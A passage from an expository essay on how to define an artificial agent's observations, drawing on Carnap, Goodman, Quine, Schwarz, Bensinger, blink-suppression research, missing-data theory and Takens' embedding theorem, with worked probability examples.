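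Moments 1, 2 and 3 all resemble one another, and 3 resembles 4, so the method produces two groups, {1, 2, 3} for red light and {3, 4} for cold. The hum occurs in 1 and 2, but {1, 2} isn't a largest possible group because 3 resembles both. The method produces no group for the hum because the hum never occurs without the red light. Goodman called this the companionship difficulty.

| Moment | Features |
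|---|---|
| 5 | red light, hum |
| 6 | hum, cold |
| 7 | cold, red light |

Here any two of the three moments share a feature, so the method groups all three and counts the group as a quality, though no feature is common to all of them. It also misses the three real qualities, because each belongs to only two of the moments. Goodman calls this problem imperfect community.

More experience can fix the first problem. A moment with only a hum would resemble 1 and 2 but not 3, so it would form a separate group with 1 and 2. More experience can't fully fix the second problem. Further moments could restore the real qualities, but 5, 6 and 7 will always resemble one another, so there will always be a largest group that contains all three and whose members share no feature. Carnap had to assume that such unlucky patterns don't arise. The person in his system can't check this assumption, because the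 similarity relation alone doesn't show whether it holds.

An agent could run into the same trouble. Suppose the hum comes from a fridge, and the agent needs to know whether the fridge is on. If it records only which past moments resembled each other overall, it may never isolate the hum. It can avoid both difficulties by storing the sound level separately from the picture and the temperature, which means giving up Carnap's idea that a moment has no parts.

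Scholars disagree about how much Carnap cared where the construction starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* reports that Quine took Carnap to be translating all meaningful talk into a language of sense-data. Friedman doubted this, because so much of the book is about structure. Goodman's two problems arise on either reading, since they depend only on the pattern of resemblances.

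### Light at the eye, for a limited time

Quine looked for the input at the surface of the body. He imagines a linguist working out an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist notes down "Rabbit" as a possible translation. To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various circumstances and records when the speaker agrees and disagrees. If the translation is right, the same things should prompt the speaker to agree to "Gavagai?" and the linguist to agree to "Rabbit?".

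Quine says that these things are stimulations rather than rabbits, because a counterfeit rabbit could prompt the same agreement and a real one might fail to if the angle or the light changed. These are the two failures of similarity again, with the presence of a rabbit as the state of the world. For vision, he identifies a stimulation with the pattern of coloured light that falls on the eye. He doesn't define it by anything further inside the head, because nerves and habits differ from person to person. Other people can check the light, at least roughly, by noting which way the speaker is facing and what is in front of the speaker.

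The pattern at a single instant isn't enough, though, because it leaves out movement, which many sentences report. Quine credits the philosopher Donald Davidson with pointing out a second problem. Suppose a device flashes a rabbit-shaped image into a sequence that otherwise contains no rabbit. The speaker might not agree to "Gavagai?", even though the same image would have prompted agreement in the middle of a rabbit's dash across the grass. So whether the image is a sign of a rabbit depends on what comes just before and after it.

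Quine therefore treats a stimulation as a pattern that unfolds over time and can have any duration up to a chosen maximum, which he calls the modulus. In the ideal experiment, the speaker is blindfolded before and after seeing the scene for a few seconds. The blindfold marks where the stimulation begins and ends. Without it, a three-second exposure would run into whatever the speaker had been looking at before. An agent that has to act at once is slightly worse off than Quine's speaker, because it can use what came before an image but not what will come after.

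He also includes the whole scene, not just the part with the rabbit. "Fine weather", for example, doesn't correspond to any particular part of what one sees. A rabbit at the edge of the visual field makes a different pattern from one in the centre, so the definition already allows for people attending less to the edges. He treats the other senses the same way as vision.

Quine uses these pieces to define the "stimulus meaning" of a sentence. A stimulation s belongs to the affirmative part if there is some stimulation s′ such that the speaker would disagree with the sentence after s′ and then, asked again after s, would agree. The change of verdict shows that s prompted the agreement. Without this requirement, almost any stimulation could qualify. For example, if the sentence means that someone is away tracking a giraffe, the speaker may agree to it all day, whatever is in view. The negative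 part is defined the same way, with agreement and disagreement swapped. The two parts together are the stimulus meaning "modulo n seconds" for that speaker at that time.

The definition has to mention n because a longer modulus includes stimulations that a shorter one excludes as too long. Suppose two lighthouses look the same except that one flashes every five seconds and the other every ten. With a modulus of four seconds, no stimulation from either contains more than one flash, so none could prompt a sailor to agree with the sentence "That's the ten-second light". With a modulus of twelve seconds, some stimulations from the same lighthouses contain two flashes ten seconds apart with darkness in between, and these could prompt the same sailor to agree.

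Quine chooses the modulus for convenience, and treats everything before it as part of the time when the speaker was learning the language or picking up other information. But earlier experience still affects the answers. A speaker who noticed rabbits in the grass earlier may agree to "Gavagai?" after seeing only a twitch there. The linguist, who hadn't noticed them, would not agree to "Rabbit?" after seeing the same twitch. Two agents can thus receive the same stimulation and rightly draw different conclusions from it.

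In later work Quine described a stimulation as the firing of a set of sensory receptors. No two people have the same layout of receptors, so strictly speaking they never share a stimulation. *Observation Sentences Revisited* (Kemp, 2022) traces this problem through Quine's writings. Davidson concluded that the shared cause, such as a rabbit, should replace the stimulation. Quine replied that this assumes what needs explaining, which is how people with different nerves manage to talk about the same rabbit. He also pointed out that a sentence like "It's dark" has no obvious object. He eventually answered the problem by proposing that natural selection has given people matching standards of similarity.

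Evolution hasn't done this for machines. Two robots with different lenses will record different readings from the same spot, so neither can use the other's past cases without converting them. A robot that gets a new camera has the same problem with its own past cases.

### Certainty about a tag

Even if the input is a stimulation, we still need to know what the agent should conclude from it. In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz (2018) gives the example of looking through a window and seeing that it is raining. If he had seriously considered the possibility that vodka was running down the street, looking wouldn't have ruled it out. In the classical Bayesian account, an agent learns by becoming certain of some proposition E and then replacing its probability for every other proposition A with P(A | E), the probability of A given E. It is hard to find a suitable E, because an experience doesn't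 seem to make any ordinary claim about the world certain.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey tried to do without certainty. On his account, a glimpse of a tablecloth in a dim room might leave someone with a probability of 0.6 that it is green and 0.4 that it is blue. Schwarz objects that this account doesn't explain where such numbers come from. Suppose a first look raises the probability of green from 0.3 to 0.6. A second look from exactly the same place should change it very little, while an equally poor look from a different angle should change it more. So the right response depends on whether the person has already had this experience, and their probabilities about the cloth's colour don't show that.

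To solve this, Schwarz imagines designing a robot that assigns probabilities to propositions. For every signal its sensors can produce, he adds an extra proposition, which he calls "imaginary" by analogy with imaginary numbers. Each possibility the robot considers then pairs a way the world might be with one of these imaginary propositions. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the matching imaginary proposition and adjusts its other probabilities accordingly. An imaginary proposition can be a bare tag such as "A" and needn't describe the signal, so the robot doesn't have to know any electrochemistry.

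In his example, the robot starts with probability 1/3 each for a red, a green and a blue tablecloth. It gives the tag I a probability of 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When it gets the signal that goes with I, the new probability of green is

(1/3 × 1/4) / (1/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/8 + 1/3 × 1/8) = 1/2,

and red and blue fall to 1/4 each. The robot now expects a second look from the same place to produce I again whatever the colour, so that look barely changes anything. Suppose it instead treated every look as independent evidence. Green would rise to 2/3 after the second look and to 99.8% after the tenth, although the robot had learnt nothing after the first. The same mistake is open to any agent that counts near-identical readings as separate past cases.

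Like sense-data, Schwarz's tags are certain, and he calls some of them sense-data. But nobody sees a tag, and a tag can't be false because it doesn't describe anything. Only the robot's conditional probabilities connect tags to tablecloths, and the robot can revise them as it learns. In the model, these probabilities represent Sellars's general knowledge about symptoms. However, the model doesn't determine which probabilities the robot should start with. As Schwarz admits, an agent with sufficiently strange starting probabilities could take the sight of red litmus paper as strong evidence that the paper is blue.

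Bare tags are also a poor basis for similarity. "A" is no more like "B" than it is like "Q", so the agent can tell only whether it has received exactly the same tag before, which will hardly ever happen with a camera. Any resemblance between tags would have to come from what they indicate about the world. Schwarz mentions a less demanding arrangement, in which the sensory system passes on its single best guess about the surroundings as the input. Such guesses would recur far more often than exact signals. But they can be wrong and resist correction, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where one of two equal lines still looks longer even to someone who knows they are equal.

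### Guesses about how the world shows up

A theory about particles predicts nothing about what an agent will see until the agent adds an assumption about how particles show up in its data. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger calls such an assumption a bridge hypothesis.

His example is an imaginary agent called Cai, whose data are rows of four colours. The rows so far are cyan-yellow-yellow-magenta, cyan-yellow-yellow-yellow, cyan-yellow-cyan-magenta, and cyan-yellow-yellow-yellow again. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid in which every tile is black, white or grey, and that the four colours show the tiles to its south, west, north and east. Two hypotheses then fit everything it has seen:

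- Hypothesis A has a simple bridge. Black tiles always look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta. The rules by which tiles change are complicated: neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but in certain arrangements white tiles turn black or black tiles turn white.
- Hypothesis B has simple rules, since neighbouring grey and white tiles swap and nothing else ever changes. The bridge contains the complication instead. It is the same as in A except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black.

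The two hypotheses predict different futures, but the data so far don't show which is true. They also have different implications for aliasing. In the third row, the northern colour is cyan. If A is true, the tile there is black and cyan in that position always indicates a black tile, whereas if B is true, the tile is grey and cyan can indicate either shade. So Cai can't tell from its observations alone whether two similar observations indicate similar states.

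An agent that prefers simple hypotheses has to weigh the simplicity of the bridge against the simplicity of the world. Bensinger warns that if bridges can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent could justify believing that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms are each linked separately to some complex experience. If bridges must be extremely simple, the agent will conclude that the world consists of things shaped like its own experiences.

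He also argues against building in a bridge that the agent can never revise, because designers aren't certain how the agent's perceptions arise from its hardware, and the hardware may change. In the example of the bent needle on the fuel gauge, a driver who could never doubt the link between needle and tank couldn't suspect the gauge, and would have to conclude that the car had started using fuel at a different rate or that petrol had appeared from nowhere.

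### What to write down

Suppose someone has to specify the observations of a robot that must learn from its camera whether doors are open. If they follow Russell, they will log shapes and colours as they appear, without labels such as "door", so the logged shape will change with the viewing angle. Sellars's objection is a reason to keep a second log of which doors were really open. If they follow Carnap, they will store whole moments and note which ones resemble each other. Goodman's examples are a reason to keep the picture, sound and touch readings separate.

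Quine's definition requires more specific decisions. The designer must choose the surface at which to measure the input, the longest stretch of time that counts as one stimulation, and the points where it starts and stops. In the terms used here, his momentary pattern is a sensor reading and his modulus is the longest window. His definition is probably the most usable, because other people can check it without knowing anything about the robot's insides. However, it gives the robot no information about what any stimulation indicates.

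Schwarz and Bensinger deal with that part, so a designer can combine their accounts with Quine's. With Schwarz's model, the designer can label the signals in any way that keeps them distinct, provided the robot learns what each label indicates and remembers which signals it has already received. Following Bensinger, the designer would also let the robot revise its assumptions about how doors affect the camera, and would record when someone replaces the lens.

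It seems best to store the readings and the interpretation separately. If the robot has misjudged what an open door looks like, it can then reinterpret the stored readings. It couldn't do this if its log contained only the words "door open".

Even a complete log of the light can't show whether an eye was covered or the place was dark, which matters for the blinking agent. A blindfolded eye and an open eye in a sealed cave both receive no light.

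## Include the state of the senses and the agent's own actions

An agent that sees only darkness might be in a cave and need a torch, or it might be wearing a blindfold and need to take it off. To know which, it has to know the condition of its eyes as well as the light that reaches them. The condition of a sense is whatever affects how it responds to the world, such as whether the eyelids are open, which way a camera points or how much dust is on the lens.

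Suppose the lights in a room are off 10% of the time, and an agent's eyes are shut half the time, independently of the lights. The agent sees darkness whenever the lights are off or its eyes are shut. A thousand moments divide up like this on average:

| | Eyes open | Eyes shut |
|---|---|---|
| Lights on | 450 (bright) | 450 (dark) |
| Lights off | 50 (dark) | 50 (dark) |

If the agent records only the light it receives, a new dark moment matches 550 earlier ones. The lights were off in 100 of those, so the chance that they are off now is 18%. If the agent also records whether its eyes are open, darkness with open eyes matches only 50 earlier moments. The lights were off in all of them, so the chance is 100%. Darkness with shut eyes matches the other 500, and the lights were off in 50 of those, so the chance is 10%, the same as before the agent took the reading.

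The 18% is an average over two very different situations and is wrong for both. A longer record of dark moments won't help, because it only makes the 18% more exact. An agent that goes by the light alone will guess that the lights are on whenever it sees darkness, and it will be wrong 100 times in a thousand. If it also takes its eyelids into account, it will be wrong only 50 times. This improvement needs little extra data, because the added input has only two values and so splits the agent's past cases into just two groups.

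The blinking agent from the earlier example would gain nothing from this input. Its lamp never goes out, so it can already infer from darkness that its eyes are shut. An observation needs a separate record of a sense's condition only when the agent can't infer that condition from the readings.

### When shut eyes are evidence

The 10% figure for shut eyes depends on the eyelids closing independently of the lights. But eyelids often respond to the world, as when people blink at a loud noise, a puff of air or a flash of light (Thomas and Irwin, 2006).

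Suppose there is a flash at 10% of the moments when an agent takes a reading, and that open eyes would always register it. A flash makes the agent shut its eyes 90% of the time. Without a flash, its eyes are shut 30% of the time. If its eyes are shut, the chance that there is a flash is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%.

Although the agent has seen nothing, it should now consider a flash two and a half times as likely as before. If it instead discards every reading taken with its eyes shut, it will keep 640 of every 1,000 readings. Only 10 of those will show a flash, so it will conclude that flashes occur less than 2% of the time.

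Statisticians face the same problem when people leave questions blank in a survey. *Missingness-MDPs* (Wendland, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard classification of missing data to agents whose sensors sometimes fail. In this model, the agent receives either the correct value of each feature of the state or a mark that means "missing".

- Data are *missing completely at random* if each pattern of gaps is equally probable in every state. A loosely attached thermometer might fail in this way, and so do the eyes in the example of the room lights.
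- Data are *missing at random* if the probability of a gap depends only on features that the agent still observes. For example, whether a patient's heart rate goes unrecorded might depend on a temperature that is on the chart.
- Data are *missing not at random* in all other cases. The flash belongs here because it makes the agent miss the flash itself, which Wendland and colleagues call self-censoring.

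The name "missing at random" is misleading because the gaps may follow a strict rule. If an agent shuts its eyes at every loud noise, the missing visual data fit the definition as long as the agent can hear the noise.

Wendland and colleagues prove that if an agent's data are missing at random or completely at random, it can update its beliefs without knowing how probable the gaps are. In the room lights example, the agent with shut eyes would calculate (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5). The 0.5 cancels, so the answer would still be 10% if the eyes were shut nine times out of ten. In the flash example, 0.9 and 0.3 don't cancel, so the agent needs to know both. Wendland and colleagues also point out that planning requires these probabilities even when belief updates don't. A driver who wants to overtake a lorry needs to know how often spray will cover the windscreen, even if the spray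 is no evidence about oncoming traffic.

Self-censoring also makes the probabilities hard to learn. In a thousand moments, the agent with the flashes will record about 10 flashes, 630 moments with open eyes and no flash, and 360 with shut eyes. It would record the same totals in a world where only 10 flashes occurred, none made it shut its eyes, and its eyes were shut for 360 of the other 990 moments. The agent can't tell from its record which world it is in unless it knows from elsewhere how common flashes are. Wendland and colleagues give guarantees only for learning methods that exclude self-censoring.

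Thomas and Irwin estimate that people spend about one hour of a 16-hour day blinking. Human blinks aren't random either. *The perceptual consequences and neurophysiology of eye blinks* (Willett, Maenner and Mayo, 2023) reports that people tend to blink at the end of a sentence or when they turn a page, and blink less during visual tasks. People who watch the same video tend to blink at the same moments, according to *Synchronization of spontaneous eyeblinks while viewing video stories*. So a person's blink is weak evidence that there wasn't much to see.

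All of this assumes that the agent can recognise a gap, so it needs some signal besides the darkness itself.

### Copies of motor commands

Animals can get a signal about their own movements in two ways. Sensors in the muscles and joints can register a movement, or the nerve centre that commands it can send a copy of the command to the centres that process sensory input.

The idea of a copy goes back to von Holst and Mittelstaedt's *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (1950). As Hoffmann (2018) recounts, they asked what the nervous system does with the stimulation that its own commands cause, whereas physiologists usually asked how a stimulus produces a movement. They called this self-caused stimulation "reafference".

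Their best-known example is a fly. When the surroundings rotate around the fly, a reflex turns it with them, which keeps its view steady. When the fly turns by itself, its view also shifts, yet the reflex doesn't turn it back. To test whether the fly switches the reflex off while it moves, they twisted its head by 180 degrees about the long axis of its body, which reversed the horizontal motion in its view. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) reports that the fly then circled continuously as soon as it started to move in either direction, so the reflex was still working.

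Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that the fly subtracts the shift it expects from the shift it senses. Suppose the fly turns 10 degrees to the left. It expects the view to shift 10 degrees to the right. With its head the normal way up, it senses exactly that shift, so nothing remains after the subtraction and the fly doesn't react. With its head upside down, the view seems to shift 10 degrees to the left. Subtracting the expected shift leaves 20 degrees to the left, as if the fly's surroundings had moved, and the fly turns further left to follow them.

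However, the experiment doesn't prove this explanation. Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, note that Mittelstaedt himself pointed out a year later that the fly needs no copy, because its urge to turn could simply add to an ordinary reflex. Twisting the head would then reverse the reflex, and the reversed reflex would turn the fly further instead of steadying it.

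Heisenberg and Wolf found better evidence with fruit flies. They glued each fly to a meter that measured how hard it tried to turn, and controlled the motion of its surroundings. During a brief attempt to turn, the fly ignored the visual motion that the turn would normally cause, but responded fast and vigorously to motion in the opposite direction. A fly that had stopped seeing motion would have ignored both directions, so they concluded that a copy of the command to turn cancels only the expected motion.

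The brain doesn't apply this copy everywhere. In *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers*, Fischer and Schnell (2022) recorded from 13 motion-sensitive cells in fruit flies that were beating their wings with their heads fixed. When the flies spontaneously tried to turn away from the recorded side, six cells showed the signal that should counteract the self-caused motion, five showed no change, and two changed slightly in the opposite direction.

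An animal can also sometimes tell from the image that its eyes have moved, because everything in view shifts at once. *Saccadic suppression enhances saliency of ecologically relevant stimuli* reports that responses in a visual area of the zebrafish brain fell by 16.1% when only the image jumped and by 27.1% when the fish made a rapid eye movement. The command to move the eyes therefore seems to add to what the image reveals. In marmosets, which are small monkeys, the image may matter much more. *Active gaze behavior organizes V1 activity in freely-moving marmosets* reports that cells in the first visual area of the cortex largely stopped responding to gaze shifts in darkness, with only 19 of 304 still showing significant suppression.

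Subtraction discards information that the animal may need for something else. The African fish that Fukutomi and Carlson study produce electric pulses to communicate and to sense nearby objects, which distort the pulses. A fish's own pulses interfere with listening for other fish, but it needs them to find objects. Separate nerve pathways treat the pulses differently. An artificial agent can keep both uses available by storing the command next to the raw reading and subtracting only when a task requires it.

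### What a blink does to vision

Closed eyelids produce no moving image that would reveal they are closed. Willett and colleagues estimate that a blink blacks out vision for 40 to 200 milliseconds, during which about a hundredth of the usual light enters the eye. People hardly ever notice this, though they readily notice when the whole scene dims for 30 milliseconds.

In *Eyeblinks and Visual Suppression*, Volkmann, Riggs and Moore (1980) tested whether the brain reduces its own sensitivity during a blink. To keep the eyelids from blocking the light, they placed a bundle of optical fibres against the roof of each volunteer's mouth and lit the retina of the right eye from behind. The volunteers sat in a dark room in opaque goggles and saw a diffuse cloud of light at the upper right, whether their eyes were open or shut. The experimenters changed the light's brightness before, during and after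 voluntary blinks, and the volunteers reported when they noticed a change.

Sensitivity to these changes fell as much as five-fold. According to Willett and colleagues, it started to fall about 100 milliseconds before the blink and returned to normal about 200 milliseconds after the blink began. The eyelids couldn't have caused this by blocking light, and the loss can't be a response to their movement because it starts before they move. The same group's follow-up, *Measurements of visual suppression during opening, closing and blinking of the eyes* (1982), found that the loss was almost as large when people closed their eyes and kept them closed, but there was little loss when they opened their eyes and kept them open. The group concluded that the suppression comes mainly from the command to close the lids.

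It is less clear how this keeps us from noticing blinks. One theory is that the brain fills in the missing picture, another that it damps the sudden changes at either end of the blink. *Human intracranial recordings link suppressed transients rather than 'filling-in' to perceptual continuity* used electrodes in the brains of 14 patients to compare blinks with blank frames in a video. In early visual areas, activity dropped about equally for both, then rose above its normal level when the picture returned. In later areas, this rise faded for blinks but not for blank frames. That favours damping, though Willett and colleagues think the brain may do both.

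Damping prevents false alarms, but it also makes a real change during a blink harder to detect, and it doesn't recover what the eye missed.

A more recent experiment shows that the brain responds differently to the same darkness depending on whether the eyes are open or shut. When the head turns, a reflex turns the eyes the other way to keep the view steady. Raat, Zobeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid switching of vestibulo-motor pathways through voluntary eyelid closure in primates*, rotated nine people from side to side in complete darkness. Their eyes moved at 74% of the speed needed to cancel the rotation when open, but only 25% when shut. Because it was dark in both cases, the difference can't have come from the light. When participants tried to open their eyes while their lids were held shut, part of the reflex came back, which suggests that the command to open the eyes matters as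 well as the position of the lids.

### Where the sense organ is

An observation that pairs a reading with an eyelid position still leaves out where the eye is. Schwarz (2026), in *Integrating centred information*, points out that the cells in the eye respond to light in the same way wherever and whenever it arrives. Vision can therefore indicate that a red wall is about a metre ahead, but not the place or time.

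The agent can't simply accept such information as a belief. Schwarz gives the example of a pencil held right in front of his face. His visual system delivers something like "pencil about 5 cm ahead", but he comes to believe that the pencil is 5 cm in front of his eyes. These claims differ because he is not located at his eyes. The difference becomes obvious if someone removes his eyes, places them elsewhere and connects them to his brain by radio. If his left eye then faces a red wall and his right eye faces a snowy mountain, he shouldn't conclude that both are straight ahead. Ordinary senses raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since our two eyes are in different places and we hear thunder after we see the lightning.

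Schwarz suggests tagging each input with the organ it came from, so that the agent learns "red wall ahead of organ A". These tags could be part of the "imaginary" propositions he proposed in 2018 for sensory signals. Alternatively, the agent's picture of the world could have a separate "you are here" marker for each organ, but he would prefer to keep one marker because standard theories of belief and decision assume only one.

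Tagging each reading with the organ that produced it prevents false matches between organs. A robot with cameras at the front and back should not treat "wall one metre ahead" from the rear camera as a repeat of the same reading from the front one, at least if it is about to drive forwards. But a tag doesn't show where the organ is now. If the camera sits on a moving arm, the robot also needs the angles of the joints. Suppose an east-facing camera shows a cup two metres ahead. The cup is two metres from the west wall if the camera is at that wall, but five metres from it if the camera has moved three metres into the room, and the images could be identical in both cases.

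Whether viewpoint belongs in the observation depends on which state the agent needs to know. To grasp the cup, the robot mostly needs the cup's position relative to its arm, and adding the cup's position in the room would stop the robot from using what it learnt about grasping cups elsewhere. But to remember where someone left the cup, the robot needs its position in the room.

### What the agent has just done

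Agents often can't measure where they are, but they usually know which actions they chose. Suppose an agent stands in the bedroom with its eyes shut and the wardrobe two steps to its left. It takes one step left. It still sees darkness and its eyes are still shut, but the wardrobe is now one step away. If its observation leaves out the step, the agent will treat the two moments as alike and walk into the wardrobe.

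The standard rule for updating beliefs includes the action for this reason. If b(s) is the probability of state s before the agent takes action a and gets reading o, the new probability of state s′ is proportional to

O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Here, T is the probability that the action turns s into s′, and O is the probability of getting the reading in s′ after that action. Both depend on the action because it can change the world, as taking a step mostly does, and how the world appears, as opening one's eyes mostly does.

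*On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested how much including the agent's actions matters in Atari video games. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, received each screen image paired with the action that came before it. It was compared with an earlier recurrent network that received only the images. The test included "flickering" versions of the games, taken from the work on the earlier network, in which the whole screen turned black half the time.

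When the screen flickered, the network that received actions paired with images averaged 2,002.5 in the game Frostbite, against 673.5 for the network without actions. In Pong it scored 7 against 1.6. A third network, which received actions and images separately, scored only 393 in Frostbite, but it almost matched the paired network in Asteroids (1,033 against 1,040.2) and tied with it in Double Dunk. When the full screen was visible at every step, the paired network had no general advantage, and in Frostbite it scored slightly less than the network without actions. Scores varied a lot from game to game, so the small differences mean little. The pattern still makes sense, because an agent that can see the result of its last move has less need to remember the move.

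A record of actions would be redundant if an agent always made the same choice after the same series of images, because anyone with the whole series could work out what it did. Zhu and colleagues accept this, but note that their network sees only ten steps at a time in training, which may not be enough to reconstruct the actions. Their agents also chose some moves at random during training, and no series of images could determine those.

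The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but including actions in an agent's history has become normal, as in *DSSP* and the work of Wendland and colleagues. Not every action belongs in every comparison, though. For example, whether a person scratched their nose on the way to the platform doesn't affect the trains.

### What an agent's choices can depend on

So far, we have decided whether to include an input by asking what it reveals about the state. In *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, Ay and Löhr (2015) point out that an agent's sensors alone don't determine which states of the world it can tell apart. It can make some distinctions only over time, through its actions. For example, a locked door and an unlocked one may look identical until the agent pushes them.

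Scott Garrabrant defines observation in terms of an agent's options, without mentioning sensors. The agent has a set of options, the environment has a set of possibilities, and an option and a possibility together determine a world. To test whether the agent can observe the weather, we sort the possible worlds into groups, such as rain and sun, and assign an option to each group. The agent can observe the weather if, for every possible assignment, it has a single option that always gives the same result as the option assigned to the group in which the world ends up.

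In his example, an agent has four options: always carry an umbrella, never carry one, carry one only if it rains, and carry one only if it's sunny. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to pick one option for rain and one for sun. For each, the agent has a single option that acts like the first in rain and the second in sun, so it can observe the weather. Without "only if it rains", it can't, because no remaining option acts like "always carry" in rain and "never carry" in sun.

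This definition helps rule out inputs. If a robot records its battery temperature but can't adjust its behaviour in response, comparing temperatures can't improve what it does. But the definition doesn't rank the remaining inputs, and it starts from a given list of options, which already reflects what the agent can respond to.

Garrabrant's definition is also all-or-nothing. An agent whose eyes are shut half the time can't make its choices follow the room lights exactly, so by this definition it can't observe them. This is true whether seeing darkness implies an 18% or a 99% chance that the lights are off, even though the difference matters to an agent deciding whether to look for the switch.

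An agent's own actions don't count as observable either. Suppose an agent can open or shut its eyes, and the rule is to choose "shut" in worlds where they are open and "open" in worlds where they are shut. No option can satisfy this rule, because in any world where the eyes are open, the agent would have to have chosen "shut". We could avoid this by treating the agent that moved its eyelids a moment ago as part of the present agent's environment. The earlier movement could then count as observable, provided the present agent's choices can depend on a record of it.

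## Choose how far back the observation reaches

An agent that keeps a record of its readings and actions still has to decide how much of its recent record to compare with earlier parts. Quine set his limit, the modulus, by convenience, but for an agent that relies on matches, the length of this window affects how often it is right. A window that is too short may leave out the one reading that would have shown which state the world was in, while one that is too long may not match any earlier stretch of the agent's experience.

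### What the blinking agent gains from memory

The blinking agent faces a lamp that switches between red and green with probability 0.05 at each step, and its eyes are open half the time. With a window of m steps, the agent compares its latest m readings with earlier stretches of the same length. Suppose for now that it has met every such window many times and later learnt the lamp's colour each time. It can then guess the colour that usually went with its current window.

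Only the agent's latest look at the lamp matters, because the lamp's chance of switching doesn't depend on its past. If that look was two steps ago and showed red, anything the agent saw earlier doesn't help further.

Let k be the number of steps since the latest look, with k = 0 if the eyes are open now. The lamp has the colour the agent last saw if it has switched an even number of times since then. By the earlier formula, the probability of this is (1 + 0.9^k)/2, which is 95% after one step and 90.5% after two. The chance that the latest look was exactly k steps ago is (1/2)^(k+1), since the eyes must have been open then and shut ever since. If the window contains no look, the agent guesses and is right half the time.

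Since the agent is always right at least half the time, we only need to add up how much each case contributes above 1/2:

accuracy = 1/2 + the sum, for k from 0 to m − 1, of (1/2)^(k+1) × 0.9^k / 2

= 1/2 + 1/4 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … + 0.45^(m−1))

= 0.5 + 0.4545 × (1 − 0.45^m).

The last step uses the formula for a geometric series, and 0.4545 is 0.25/0.55. As m grows, 0.45^m goes to zero and the accuracy approaches 21/22, or about 95.5%. The missing 1/22 is the decodability error worked out earlier. More memory can't remove this error because it comes from switches that happen while the eyes are shut.

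A longer window requires more past cases. Each reading can be red, green or dark, so there are 3^m possible windows, and the agent needs past cases for each one it meets. Suppose it has only one past case with the same window and copies the colour from that case. If the best guess for that window is right with probability q, the copied colour is right when the best guess is right for both cases or wrong for both, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². By the same sum as before, the overall probability that the copied colour is right is 0.5 + 0.4202 × (1 − 0.405^m).

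| Window (steps) | Accuracy with many precedents | Accuracy with one precedent | Possible windows | Times an all-red window occurs in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 3 | 250 |
| 2 | 86.3% | 85.1% | 9 | 119 |
| 3 | 91.3% | 89.2% | 27 | 56 |
| 4 | 93.6% | 90.9% | 81 | 27 |
| 5 | 94.6% | 91.6% | 243 | 13 |
| 8 | 95.4% | 92.0% | 6,561 | 1.4 |

Lengthening the window from four steps to eight improves accuracy by less than two percentage points at best, and it multiplies the number of possible windows by 81. An agent with one precedent for each eight-step window is right 92.0% of the time, so it would do better with a four-step window and many precedents. With no precedent, it can only guess and is right half the time.

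Most of those 6,561 windows lead to the same few guesses, because only the latest look and its age matter. An agent that knew this could merge them into 17 groups, but one that compares windows reading by reading would not group them this way.

### What sets the shortest adequate window

The 0.45 in the formula is the chance that the eyes are shut at a given step (0.5) times the share of information about the lamp that remains after a step (0.9). Each step added to the window shrinks the gap to the ceiling to 45% of its previous size. Five steps are enough to get within one percentage point of the ceiling.

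Now suppose the eyes are open only a tenth of the time. The factor becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the ceiling falls to about 76%. The agent needs a window of 16 steps to get within one percentage point of that ceiling, and there are 43 million possible windows of that length. If instead the lamp picked a colour afresh at every step, the factor would be zero and old readings would be useless, so a window of one step would be as good as any.

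The window should usually reach back to the last informative reading, but no further than the information stays relevant. Some states can only be identified from several readings, such as the train's speed, which requires two positions. An agent that crosses the dark bedroom by counting steps needs a window that reaches back to when it last touched something. Sometimes the useful reading is arbitrarily old. A visitor who heard the gate code at breakfast needs it at midnight, but a window long enough to include breakfast would never match any other, so the visitor needs some other kind of memory.

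The number of steps in an observation doesn't determine how far back it reaches unless the time between steps is known. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second needs 30 times as many pictures to cover the same span as one that takes a picture every second. It is probably easier to choose the span first and then decide how many readings to take from it.

### How many readings identify a state

For systems in which chance plays no part, there is a theorem that gives a number. The Dutch mathematician Floris Takens published it in 1981. It covers a system whose state s changes at each step by a fixed smooth rule T, and an observer who gets a single number h(s) from each state. A window of k readings is then

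(h(s), h(Ts), h(T²s), …, h(T^(k−1)s)).

Suppose it takes d numbers to locate a state, and the possible states form a smooth, bounded space without edges. Takens proved that for typical T and h, a window of 2d + 1 readings is an *embedding*, meaning that different states always give different windows and the conversion between states and windows is smooth in both directions. *Takens' embedding theorem with a continuous observable* (2015) emphasizes that one kind of measurement is enough. An observer who records only the height of one float in a tank could in principle recover everything else about the water's motion, if the motion has few enough dimensions.

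A rough count shows where the 2d comes from. Describing a pair of states takes 2d numbers. The observer can confuse the two states only if they agree on every reading in the window. Each agreement is one equation, which normally removes one dimension from the set of confusable pairs. After 2d equations, some isolated pairs may remain, and one more equation normally removes them.

Many systems settle into a small part of the space of possible states, called the attractor. In 1991 Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli showed that the number of readings that is enough depends on the attractor's dimension. They used the box-counting dimension, which is D if the number of boxes of side r needed to cover the attractor grows like 1/r^D as r shrinks. D need not be a whole number. Their theorem requires the number of readings to be more than twice D.

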